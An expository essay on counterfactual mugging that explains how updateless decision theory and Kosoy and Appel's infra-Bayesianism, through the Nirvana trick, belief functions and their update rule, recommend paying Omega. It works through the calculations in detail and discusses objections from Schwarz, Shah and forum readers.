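# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and counterfactual mugging

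## Counterfactual mugging and the case for ignoring what you have learned

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. It is one of several puzzles in which a predictor acts on its prediction of what the agent will do. The best known is Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) added a case in which the prediction concerns a choice the agent may never get to make.

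Omega, a powerful and completely honest being whose predictions are always right, tosses a fair coin. On one outcome, Omega explains the game to the agent and asks for $100. On the other, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100. Writers differ on which outcome is heads, so it is clearer to call the outcomes the asking branch and the reward branch.

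Nesov designed the problem to rule out easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money, so it could not have promised beforehand to pay. Omega will never come back. The coin is deterministic, so even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, no parallel self collects the prize. The agent knows that it lost the toss, and it will get nothing in return for paying.

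Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once Omega has asked, the same two options look like this:

| | Value before the toss | Value after Omega has asked |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is over which column the agent should act on.

### Why the standard theories refuse

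Philosophers usually start from one of two theories. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would cause, while under evidential decision theory, the agent judges it by how good an outcome to expect given that the act is performed. The theories disagree in Newcomb's problem because taking only the closed box is strong evidence of a favorable prediction but can no longer influence that prediction.

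In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential decision theory again give the same answer, which is not to pay. An agent that has heard Omega's request first conditions on it in the ordinary Bayesian way, which gives the reward branch probability zero and the asking branch probability one. Paying then causes only the loss of $100. Paying is also evidence that Omega would have handed over $10,000 in the reward branch, but a branch with probability zero contributes nothing to an expectation. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly gives "No" as the answer under both theories.

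The refusal is awkward because the same agent would have planned to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent of either school would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences never reverse in this way. To state this precisely, we can define a policy as a rule for what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. The only two policies that matter here are paying on request and refusing on request. Whenever two policies differ only in what the agent does after some observation, a dynamically consistent agent's preference between the two continuations, once it has made the observation, matches its earlier preference between the two whole policies.

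Ordinary conditioning usually delivers dynamic consistency, and it is worth seeing exactly where it stops doing so. Write A for the asking branch, R for the reward branch, and V for the expected payoff of a policy π within a branch. The value of the policy before the toss is

EU(π) = P(A) · V(π, A) + P(R) · V(π, R).

In most decision problems, two policies that differ only in their response to a request earn the same amount when no request comes. The second term is then the same for both policies, so an agent can ignore it without affecting the comparison. In counterfactual mugging, the second term is $5,000 for the payer and zero for the refuser. An agent that conditions on having received the request therefore ignores the term on which the two policies differ most.

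The inconsistency can also cost the agent money. Nesov observes that an agent with some warning could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it turns Omega down, which would make refusing more expensive than paying. An agent that foresees its own refusal should be willing to pay any amount below $4,950 for such a contract, even though the contract would force it to do something it will consider foolish at the time. An AI system in the same position would have an incentive to rewrite itself, which LessWrong describes as inherently risky.

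### Updateless decision theory

One way out is to choose a policy before making any observations and never revise it. The idea is older than Nesov's post. According to a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 that Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, had proposed to plan all his future decisions to maximise his expected utility as judged at the time of planning, and then stick to the plan. Von Korff also had an accompanying puzzle about a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day.

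The version that caught on comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which puts the reader in the place of a decision algorithm that receives an input, containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. The algorithm has a fixed list of programs that might describe the world. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run if it gave that output on that input, and it picks the output with the best expected result. Programs that never give the algorithm this input, and don't depend on its output in any other way, don't affect the comparison. But the algorithm never sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest, as a Bayesian update would.

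Dai's program for counterfactual mugging starts the agent with $100. If the agent would pay when asked, it ends with $0 in the asking branch and $10,100 in the reward branch, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Paying can still be the better choice when Omega's predictions are imperfect. Because the prize is a hundred times the payment and the branches are equally likely, an agent that values money linearly does better by paying whenever this raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

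The first version had a flaw. It chose the best output for the input at hand and relied on those separate choices to add up to the best overall strategy. Dai later found an apparent counterexample, in a passage that *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, quotes. His repair, published in February 2010 as *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, was to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes for every mapping f from inputs to outputs

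EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world programs, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. It keeps the mapping with the highest value, f\*. When an input X arrives it returns f\*(X), with no further calculation of expected utility. In counterfactual mugging the agent has only one decision to make, so the 2009 and 2010 versions agree: pay.

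Such an agent still uses its observations, because a policy takes them as inputs. Dai's second example involves an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm states the probability of red and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best expected score gives ½ at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian would. The agent learns only through its policy, and the weights it gives to possible worlds when comparing policies stay fixed.

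Many readers found this hard to accept. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one asked why anyone would use "your old prior instead of your current posterior". Another pointed out that the agent knows how the coin fell, that its earlier self did not, and that rational people are supposed to update on new information. On this view, updateless decision theory (UDT) arbitrarily forbids conditioning because conditioning leads the agent to refuse to pay.

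The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a related objection to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devised and which is closely related to UDT. His example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Schwarz argues that taking both boxes is rational because the agent can see what is in them and is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. He grants that people who take both mostly leave with $1,000, while those who take one mostly leave with a million, but he thinks this shows only that rational choosers can do badly when someone rewards irrationality.

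A defender of UDT replies that updating is valuable only because it ordinarily helps agents carry out good plans, and that when updating conflicts with the plan, agents should follow the plan. One of Nesov's commenters said that, for a rational agent, asking what it would do in a situation and asking what it would like to precommit to doing there should be the same question. Another argued that an agent that refuses to pay in situations like this one will, if it can, modify itself into an agent that pays, so a theory on which agents should refuse also implies that they should replace it.

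The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant from the same thread, supports ignoring the coin toss without averaging over its outcomes. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An agent that conditions on the toss refuses either way and ends with nothing, while one that would pay either way ends up $9,900 ahead. This is a good argument against treating conditioning as beyond question, but a weaker one for paying in Nesov's original game, where an agent that pays when asked ends up $100 poorer.

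Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the prior. Another commenter imagined a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A further comment notes that an agent has no reason to pay if its prior and utility function never covered the reward branch. UDT specifies how to act on a given prior but not which prior an agent should have, so it cannot settle the objection that the right prior already includes the result of the toss.

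### Infra-Bayesianism and its claim

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, came to these puzzles from machine learning theory. In 2020 they began a sequence of posts on what they call infra-Bayesianism, whose first purpose was to explain how an agent can learn when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An agent that is a small part of a large world cannot count on this, because it has to be able to compute with its hypotheses and the world may be far too complicated for that. Kosoy illustrated the remedy, which is to use sets of probability distributions, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. In her example, an agent facing an endless string of bits suspects that every second bit is zero but has no idea about the others. A single distribution would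 have to assign odds to those other bits, so the agent instead uses the set of all distributions in which every second bit is zero.

Within such a set the agent has Knightian uncertainty, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the members. (It can still hold an ordinary prior over several such sets.) With nothing to average over, Kosoy and Appel fall back on maximin expected utility. For a set of environments B, the agent picks the policy

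π\* = argmax_π min_{e ∈ B} E[U | π, e],

that is, the one whose expected utility is highest in the worst environment of the set. They picture the minimum as an opponent, Murphy, who looks at the policy and then picks the environment. The pessimism buys a guarantee, since an agent whose true environment lies anywhere in B can expect at least this much. Murphy picks environments and not outcomes, though. If every environment in the set contains a fair coin, the agent still averages over heads and tails as usual.

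Kosoy told Filan that an agent cannot have a complete model of a predictor that is modelling the agent. Omega is therefore another environment too complicated to appear among the agent's hypotheses. When she and Appel introduced the sequence, they promised "UDT behavior while still having an update rule" and said the rule would be dynamically consistent. In the interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, including counterfactual mugging, but soon softened this to "a very large class" of them. She also said that UDT had lacked a formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory need a way to precommit, which she called an "external crutch", if they are to pay Omega. Without one, they abandon their original plan, as does an agent that updates each distribution in its set separately.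 Infra-Bayesian agents instead use an update rule that keeps track of what they stood to gain in the branches that did not happen.

*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) says that nobody designed the concepts of infra-Bayesianism to reproduce UDT, and that the agreement follows from maximising worst-case expected utility. This is the closest anyone comes to calling UDT's refusal to update an arbitrary extra that the theory makes unnecessary, and Kosoy and Appel do not say so themselves. adamShimi's account is hard to reconcile with Kosoy and Appel's initial list of requirements. The first was an update rule with dynamic consistency, and the third was the ability to represent any UDT problem in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging is dynamically inconsistent, so an update rule designed for dynamic consistency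 may recommend paying more because of that requirement than because of maximin.

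## How the agent's beliefs represent a predictor

In machine learning theory, an environment takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. These probabilities can't depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which makes Omega hard to describe. In the reward branch, Omega decides whether to pay the agent $10,000 based on what the agent would have done if it had been asked to pay. An agent that would have paid and one that would have refused have behaved identically up to that point, so an ordinary environment would have to treat them the same.

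Kosoy and Appel call something like Omega a policy-dependent environment. We can write it as a function e(π, h, a), which gives the probabilities of the next observation after history h and action a when the agent's whole policy is π. Murphy, however, chooses among ordinary environments, so Kosoy and Appel use a construction they call the Nirvana trick to convert policy-dependent environments into ordinary ones.

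### Writing a prediction into each environment

The construction fixes each possible policy π′ in the policy slot, which gives an ordinary environment e_π′(h, a) = e(π′, h, a). In that environment, Omega behaves as if it had predicted π′, whatever the agent's actual policy. Kosoy and Appel then add a rule that if the agent ever takes an action π′ does not prescribe, the history ends in Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of infinite utility. Murphy chooses from the set of all these environments after seeing the agent's actual policy.

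Murphy chooses the environment that minimizes the agent's expected utility. Even a tiny chance of Nirvana makes that utility infinite, so Murphy avoids every environment in which the agent might prove the prediction wrong. If only the environment with the correct prediction remains, the agent faces the same choice as it would with an accurate predictor. The agent cannot model Omega completely, but this does not matter because it never has to model how Omega reaches its predictions.

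In counterfactual mugging, Omega can make only two relevant predictions, "pays" and "refuses", so the set has two environments. Both contain the same fair coin. The table gives the expected value of each policy in each environment before the toss, with and without the Nirvana rule.

| Agent's policy | Prediction in the environment | With Nirvana | Without Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | "Pays" | $4,950 | $4,950 |
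| Pay | "Refuses" | ∞ | −$50 |
| Refuse | "Pays" | ∞ | $5,000 |
| Refuse | "Refuses" | $0 | $0 |

An agent whose policy is to pay can expect $4,950 in the "pays" environment. In the "refuses" environment, it has a one-half chance of being asked for the money, in which case it pays, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. Murphy therefore picks the "pays" environment. An agent that refuses would reach Nirvana half the time in the "pays" environment, so Murphy picks "refuses" and the agent gets nothing. The maximin agent pays because the worst case is $4,950 if it pays and $0 if it refuses.

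Without Nirvana, Murphy can mispredict the agent without penalty. Murphy then puts the payer in the "refuses" environment, where it loses $100 in the asking branch and receives nothing in the reward branch, an average of −$50. The refuser's worst case is still $0, so the agent refuses. Maximin alone, applied to the set of possible predictions, gives the same answer as causal and evidential decision theory. To get the agent to pay, Kosoy and Appel must also stop Murphy from choosing a false prediction.

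The construction works only for deterministic policies. If the agent could choose to pay with probability one-half when asked, it would have a one-quarter chance of contradicting either prediction. Both environments would then offer infinite expected utility, and randomising would look better than any deterministic policy. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by treating randomisation as a deterministic decision to consult a random number generator in the environment. They also require that, for every policy, Murphy has at least one option without Nirvana. Otherwise the agent would ignore everything else to pursue Nirvana, which it will never receive.

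### Belief functions and pseudocausality

A set of environments can contain redundant members. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1, one environment always returns 0, and another always returns 1. Adding a third environment that copies the agent's choice changes nothing, because whatever the agent does, the third environment behaves like one of the other two. Kosoy and Appel call this third environment a chameleon. To remove this redundancy, they represent the agent's beliefs with a belief function Θ, which assigns to each policy π the set Θ(π) of things that might happen under that policy.

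Each member of Θ(π) is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a distribution over histories whose weights need not add up to one. The second, b, is a number that matters only once the agent has updated, and until then it is zero. The value of a policy is

E_Θ(π)(U) = min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of [m(U) + b],

where m(U) is the expected utility of the histories in m. For counterfactual mugging we can write the belief function directly, leaving out Nirvana and some redundant members that the full definition adds:

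- Θ(pay) contains one distribution: ½ on "asked, pays, loses $100" and ½ on "not asked, receives $10,000".
- Θ(refuse) contains one distribution: ½ on "asked, refuses, loses nothing" and ½ on "not asked, receives nothing".

Kosoy and Appel sort such hypotheses by how closely they resemble sets of ordinary environments. In a causal hypothesis, every distribution comes from an environment that also specifies what would happen under every other policy. The belief function above is not causal, since no ordinary environment could pay $10,000 to an agent that would pay if asked and nothing to one that would refuse, when neither has been asked. An acausal hypothesis is free of Nirvana and need only meet some general conditions. One is that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now, so Omega may fill a box because the agent will take one box for the next hundred rounds, but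 not because it will do so forever.

Between the two lies the pseudocausal hypothesis, which is also free of Nirvana and has to satisfy one further requirement, Condition P. Let F(π′) be the set of histories that can occur under policy π′. The condition states that, for all policies π and π′,

if (m, b) is in Θ(π) and m gives weight only to histories in F(π′), then (m, b) is also in Θ(π′).

If two policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under a distribution, that distribution must be possible under both policies or neither. An environment that responds only to actions would behave the same way under both policies.

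Counterfactual mugging satisfies Condition P. The distribution in Θ(pay) gives probability ½ to a history in which the agent is asked and pays, which cannot occur under the policy of refusing. The distribution in Θ(refuse) likewise gives probability ½ to a history in which the agent is asked and refuses, which cannot occur under the policy of paying. Neither distribution fits the other policy, so the condition does not require either set to contain anything more.

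In the informal version of the test that Appel gives in a comment on the sequence, a mispredicted agent must have a real chance of reaching the situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. That chance is 50 percent in counterfactual mugging, because the coin alone decides whether Omega asks, and 100 percent in Newcomb's problem, because the agent always gets to choose. If Nirvana gives infinite utility, any chance above zero is enough, but a finite reward would require a larger chance.

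### Transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails the test. In Kosoy and Appel's version, Omega puts $100 in a transparent box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that box. A second box always contains $1. A policy specifies what the agent does on seeing the first box full and on seeing it empty, so there are four policies and four possible predictions.

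| If full / if empty | Value if Omega predicts correctly | Prediction Murphy picks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box / one box | $100 | Two boxes / one box | $0 |
| One box / two boxes | $100 | Two boxes / two boxes | $1 |
| Two boxes / one box | $0 | The correct one | $0 |
| Two boxes / two boxes | $1 | The correct one | $1 |

The agent in the second row would take one box if it saw the $100, but Murphy picks the environment in which Omega has predicted that it always takes two. The box is therefore empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and leaves with $1. The prediction is false only about what the agent would do with a full box, which it never sees, so Murphy can choose this environment without any chance of the agent reaching Nirvana. The policy now ties with always taking two boxes, although it earns $100 with an accurate predictor.

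Condition P fails at the same point. The outcome "box empty, agent takes both" belongs to Θ for the policy in the last row. It is also compatible with the policy in the second row, whose set contains only "box full, agent takes one". To satisfy the condition, we would have to add this outcome to that set, which would lower the second policy's worst case from $100 to $1.

A small error rate fixes this. Suppose Omega does the wrong thing with the box 1 percent of the time. If Murphy now picks the prediction "always two boxes" for the agent in the second row, the agent has a 1 percent chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and reaching Nirvana. To prevent that, Murphy has to predict correctly, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. Always taking two boxes is worth only 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2. An error rate of one in a million would work equally well, but an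 error rate of zero would not, and it is odd for a theory of choice to change its answer over so small a difference.

Kosoy and Appel deal with the perfect case in two ways. The first uses the acausal belief function as it stands, which gives the first two policies their $100 and doesn't involve ordinary environments. The second allows events that have zero probability but still count as possible, so Murphy has to avoid even these chances of Nirvana. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same difficulty. In that problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, the traveller dies in the desert and never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. Counterfactual mugging needs no such fix, even with a perfect Omega, because Omega's prediction doesn't affect whether it asks.

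### The objection that Nirvana is a trick

An infinite reward that the agent never receives looks like a device for getting the desired answer. One critic complained that the theory adds an option only to ignore it, and cited transparent Newcomb as a case where the trick merely gives back what one puts in. A reader of Thomas Larson's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) objected more precisely that the procedure seemed to be evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong, and that Nirvana seemed to disguise those credences. The reply conceded this for Newcomb's problem but gave counterfactual mugging as a case where the behaviour differs, because an agent that follows UDT pays even after seeing how the coin landed.

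This reply depends on how the agent updates, which is separate from Nirvana. Before the toss, an evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega predicts correctly also compares $4,950 with $0 and plans to pay. The reader's objection is right about the encoding, since Nirvana expresses the assumption that Omega does not make mistakes. But that assumption is already part of the puzzle, so it is reasonable to use it.

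Kosoy and Appel also proved that their theory can work without Nirvana. Their Theorem 3.1 states that adding Nirvana to any pseudocausal hypothesis in a prescribed way produces a causal one, and that removing Nirvana again recovers exactly the original. This theorem concerns hypotheses about policies that specify what to do up to some finite time, and another theorem extends such hypotheses to complete policies. Since Murphy never chooses a distribution with a chance of Nirvana, removing it leaves the value of every policy unchanged. In counterfactual mugging, removing Nirvana leaves the two single-member sets given earlier, which are worth $4,950 and $0, so starting from these sets gives the same answer.

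The drawback is that the dependence on policy is now explicit. Θ(pay) contains the $10,000 because whoever wrote down the hypothesis put it there. Kosoy and Appel call their treatment of such puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. They are much more interested in whether an agent that starts with a broad prior and meets the problem repeatedly could learn that hypothesis.

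In 2021 Appel defended Nirvana further by deriving it from a more general rule. He distinguishes third-person from first-person hypotheses. A third-person hypothesis describes how the whole history of the world might go, and gives the agent's choices no special place. A first-person hypothesis takes a policy and returns what would happen under it. The obvious way to turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one is to update on the history being one the policy could have produced. Each distribution then loses the weight it gave to other histories, and we have to decide how much utility to assign to that lost weight.

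Appel compares two answers, using a scale on which utility runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one distribution gave the fact a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. If lost weight counts for nothing, the first distribution can be worth at most 0.2, so the minimum will tend to follow the distribution that fitted the fact badly. If lost weight counts as the best possible outcome, the first distribution is worth at least 0.8 and the second at least 0.2, so the minimum will tend to follow the one that fitted well. The second answer is clearly better, and it amounts to treating any history that the agent's actions contradict as maximally good. When utility has no upper limit, that value is infinite. (The rule is only for facts about the agent's own choices. After an observation, the agent has to count what it would really have gained elsewhere.)

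In counterfactual mugging, for example, we start with a third-person hypothesis that contains both the distribution in which the agent pays and the one in which it refuses. Updating on the policy of paying removes half the weight of the second distribution and replaces it with infinite utility, so Murphy chooses the first, which is worth $4,950. Updating on refusing leaves $0 in the same way. The infinite utility, or Nirvana, comes from the update itself and isn't added by hand. In a later review of *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out" of the mathematics.

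The derivation depends on which distributions the third-person hypothesis contains. If it contained only the one in which the agent refuses, paying would contradict it and seem infinitely good, and vice versa. Appel concludes that a third-person hypothesis should leave the agent's policy radically uncertain, since otherwise the agent will act mainly to defy predictions about itself. His argument for treating contradictions as maximally good also depends on the agent attending to the worst case.

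### Whether paying depends on pessimism

Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for his *Alignment Newsletter*, saw no reason that the theory had to use worst-case reasoning. He suspected that best-case reasoning could give the same results if other parts of the theory changed to match. In the comments, he asked Kosoy about a version of Newcomb's problem in which a wrong prediction brings an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward, and she agreed that the behaviour would be the same. Appel objected that Murphy would always mispredict an agent facing such a penalty, so every policy would be equally hopeless. Shah explained that he meant the penalty to go with best-case reasoning, under which the agent assumes that a misprediction will not happen.

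The same reversal works in counterfactual mugging. With the penalty, paying is worth $4,950 in the "pays" environment and minus infinity in the other, so its best case is $4,950. The best case for refusing is $0, so the optimist pays. Without the penalty, the optimist hopes that Omega will mistake it for a payer. The best case for refusing is then $5,000, which beats $4,950 for paying, so the optimist refuses. Optimists and pessimists both pay if the theory rules out false predictions and refuse if it doesn't, so paying does not depend on pessimism about Omega.

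Kosoy prefers worst-case reasoning because its guarantee carries over to learning. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and cares enough about the long run, then whenever the true environment satisfies one of those hypotheses, the agent will get at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. She told Shah that best-case reasoning offers nothing comparable. This is a good reason to build a learning agent around maximin, but it doesn't directly bear on whether to pay Omega.

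When another commenter worried about planning for the worst, Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, and that an agent can learn the odds of many things. The agent already knows the odds of Omega's coin, so Murphy does not choose how it lands. If Murphy could choose the outcome of the toss as well as the prediction, the agent would refuse to pay, because the worst case would be −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

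## What the agent does once it has been asked to pay

Before the toss, an infra-Bayesian agent and a causal decision theory agent both plan to pay. They differ only after Omega has asked for the $100, so whether the infra-Bayesian agent pays depends on how it updates.

### Updating without forgetting the other branch

Suppose an agent has two distributions in its set and then observes something that has probability 0.5 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Kosoy and Appel's rule cuts each distribution down to the histories that fit the observation and does not rescale what remains, so the two now have total weights of 0.5 and 0.01. They reject applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately because the agent would then treat the two alike, even though the observation was fifty times as likely under the first.

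On its own, this step would make matters worse, because the lost weight would contribute no utility and Murphy would favour the distribution that fitted badly. Rohin Shah's summary of the sequence explains that the second distribution got most of its expected utility from histories that the agent has now ruled out. Kosoy and Appel store this utility in b, the second part of each pair (m, b), which was zero before the update. They call each pair an a-measure, short for affine measure.

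In symbols, when the agent observes a history h, each pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m_h, b + m_¬h(U)).

Here m_h is the part of m on histories that begin with h, and m_¬h(U) is the expected utility under m from all other histories. The value of a pair is still m(U) + b, and the agent still judges each option by its worst case.

Kosoy and Appel motivate b with an example that has no predictor. The agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In another, REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while naming the side it saw is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25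 in REVERSE HEADS. By maximin, the agent should plan always to say "tails".

Now the coin lands heads. Since the agent would have said "tails" on tails, b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer on seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", ignoring the other branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", ignoring the other branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", with b | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
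| "Tails", with b | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that ignores the other branch becomes indifferent between paying and refusing, although it had a clear preference before the toss. If the agent includes the other branch through the term b, each policy has the value it had before the toss.

To calculate b, the agent has to know its utility function and what it would have done on the histories it did not observe. An ordinary Bayesian can update without knowing either. The right answer can depend on what the agent would have done on those histories. If it would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails, b would be 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". Appel concedes that real agents do not know their whole policy for situations they never met, and he treats the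 requirement as part of a theoretical ideal. This difficulty does not arise in counterfactual mugging because the agent makes no choice in the reward branch.

### The sums after the request

Kosoy and Appel list counterfactual mugging among the problems their theory solves but don't show the calculation. In the "pays" environment, half the weight is on the asking branch and half is on the reward branch, where Omega hands over $10,000. Once Omega has asked, the asking branch's half stays in m, and the reward branch contributes b = ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. In the "refuses" environment, m again has weight ½, but b is $0 because Omega would have paid nothing.

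Because of Nirvana, Murphy still has to pick the environment with the correct prediction. Paying is therefore worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth ½ × $0 + $0 = $0, so the agent pays.

Strictly, utilities in the theory run from 0 to 1, and the update restores that scale at the end by subtracting one constant from every value and dividing by another. If −$100 counts as 0 and $10,000 as 1, paying is worth 100/201 and refusing 1/201, so the ranking is the same. The divisor, 201/202, replaces the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule, though the asking branch has a probability of only ½. Appel warns against reading these divisors as true probabilities, since they measure how much value is still at stake. Here almost all the value is at stake, because whether the agent counts the $10,000 still depends on its answer.

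Taking out one ingredient at a time shows which of them the agent needs in order to pay.

| Version of the calculation | Pay | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nirvana and b | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Nirvana without b, weights restored to one | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| b without Nirvana | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |
| Nirvana-free belief function with b | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Nirvana-free belief function without b, weights restored to one | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

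With a set of environments, the agent needs both Nirvana and b. Leaving m at its reduced weight also matters. If the agent kept b but restored m to a full unit, it would still pay $100 but would refuse any request above $5,000, whereas before the toss it would have planned to pay anything up to $10,000.

The Nirvana-free belief function shows more clearly why the agent pays. Each policy has only one distribution there, so Murphy has no choice to make and the pessimism of maximin has no effect. After the request, paying and refusing each have half a unit of weight, but b is $5,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, and this difference is the only reason the agent pays.

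With a single ordinary environment, b is the same for every option and does not affect the comparison. In counterfactual mugging, b depends on what the agent is about to do. To evaluate a continuation, Kosoy and Appel first combine it with the agent's behaviour elsewhere, then find the distributions that Θ gives for the resulting policy, and only then restrict them to what the agent has observed. An agent considering refusal therefore works out what a refuser would have received in the reward branch. If it instead fixed b at $5,000 when Omega asked, regardless of what it then did, refusing would be worth $5,000 and paying would be worth $4,950.

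### Why the agent keeps to its plan

Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5 states that an agent updating this way is dynamically consistent, whatever its policy and utility function. The theorem covers causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses.

The reason is an identity that they prove just before it. For a given history and given behaviour elsewhere, there are two constants, k and P, such that every continuation satisfies

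value of the whole policy before = k + P × value of the continuation after.

Since P is positive and neither constant depends on the continuation, the ranking cannot change. (If nothing the agent can still do makes a difference, P is zero and the update is undefined.) In counterfactual mugging, k is 1/202 and P is 201/202. For paying, the right-hand side is 1/202 + (201/202) × (100/201) = ½, which is the plan's value before the toss on the scale from 0 to 1.

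The identity also shows that an agent comparing paying with refusing after the request is comparing the two whole policies by their value before the toss, on a different scale. The update lets the agent replace everything it knew about the unobserved histories with one number for each distribution. The agent can also update on its observations one at a time and get the same result as updating on all of them at once.

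### Whether the agent is still updateless

The agent learns from the request how the coin fell. After that, m gives no weight to the reward branch, and the agent doesn't expect to receive the $10,000. But it still counts $5,000 from that branch in favour of paying.

Appel's general form of the update rule leaves open which function, g, the agent uses to value the histories it has ruled out. Setting g to zero means not caring about those histories, and Appel says this gives the closest match to conventional probability theory. An agent that updated this way would have b = 0 for both policies and would refuse to pay. For the agent to pay, g has to be its own utility function, a choice Appel justifies on the grounds that dynamic consistency requires it. So the theory still relies on updatelessness, but as part of the update rule. The agent revises its beliefs about the coin and keeps valuing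 its options as it did before the toss.

One reader of the sequence asked why the agent should follow its earlier self in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, where the earlier self wants it to say "tails" and the present self is indifferent. The reader then sharpened the conflict by supposing that "heads" earns 0.1 instead of 0 in REVERSE HEADS when the coin lands heads. On the present branch alone, the worst case is now 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". With b included, the worst case is 0.3 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent still says "tails".

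Kosoy answered that the same question arises for Bayesianism, since if priors are subjective, it is unclear why present beliefs should follow from past ones by Bayes' rule. She argued that an agent able to control its later selves would want them to act well by its own standards. This leads to Bayes' rule for an agent with a single prior and to the new update rule for an infra-Bayesian agent. She added that learning guarantees are also stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it.

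Economics supports the parallel. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They prove that, for agents that maximise expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only rule that respects earlier plans without depending on which options were available. Still, Kosoy's reply explains only why an earlier self, or a designer, would want to install the rule, and gives the present self no reason of its own to welcome it. She also allowed that an earlier self may have reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance when the later self has run computations that the earlier one had not. That exception doesn't help an agent that wants to refuse Omega. The agent could work out before the toss exactly what it would think on either outcome, so it learns nothing from the toss about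 how to reason.

Appel replied by asking what the reader would do if counterfactual mugging happened once, what they would do if it happened repeatedly, and whether, if warned, they would pay for a way to force their later self to hand over the money. As an argument for paying Omega, this is circular, because it defends the update rule by appealing to the verdict the rule is supposed to deliver. The question about commitment avoids the circularity, since even a causal decision theorist would buy the commitment, but it shows only what the earlier self wants, which the reader had not disputed. Repetition makes paying more attractive, but it also changes the problem if paying now can affect what Omega predicts later. Appel's questions work better as a test of whether the reader's intuitions are consistent. Someone who already thinks that one should pay in the one-shot case has no good reason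 to reject b in the coin example.

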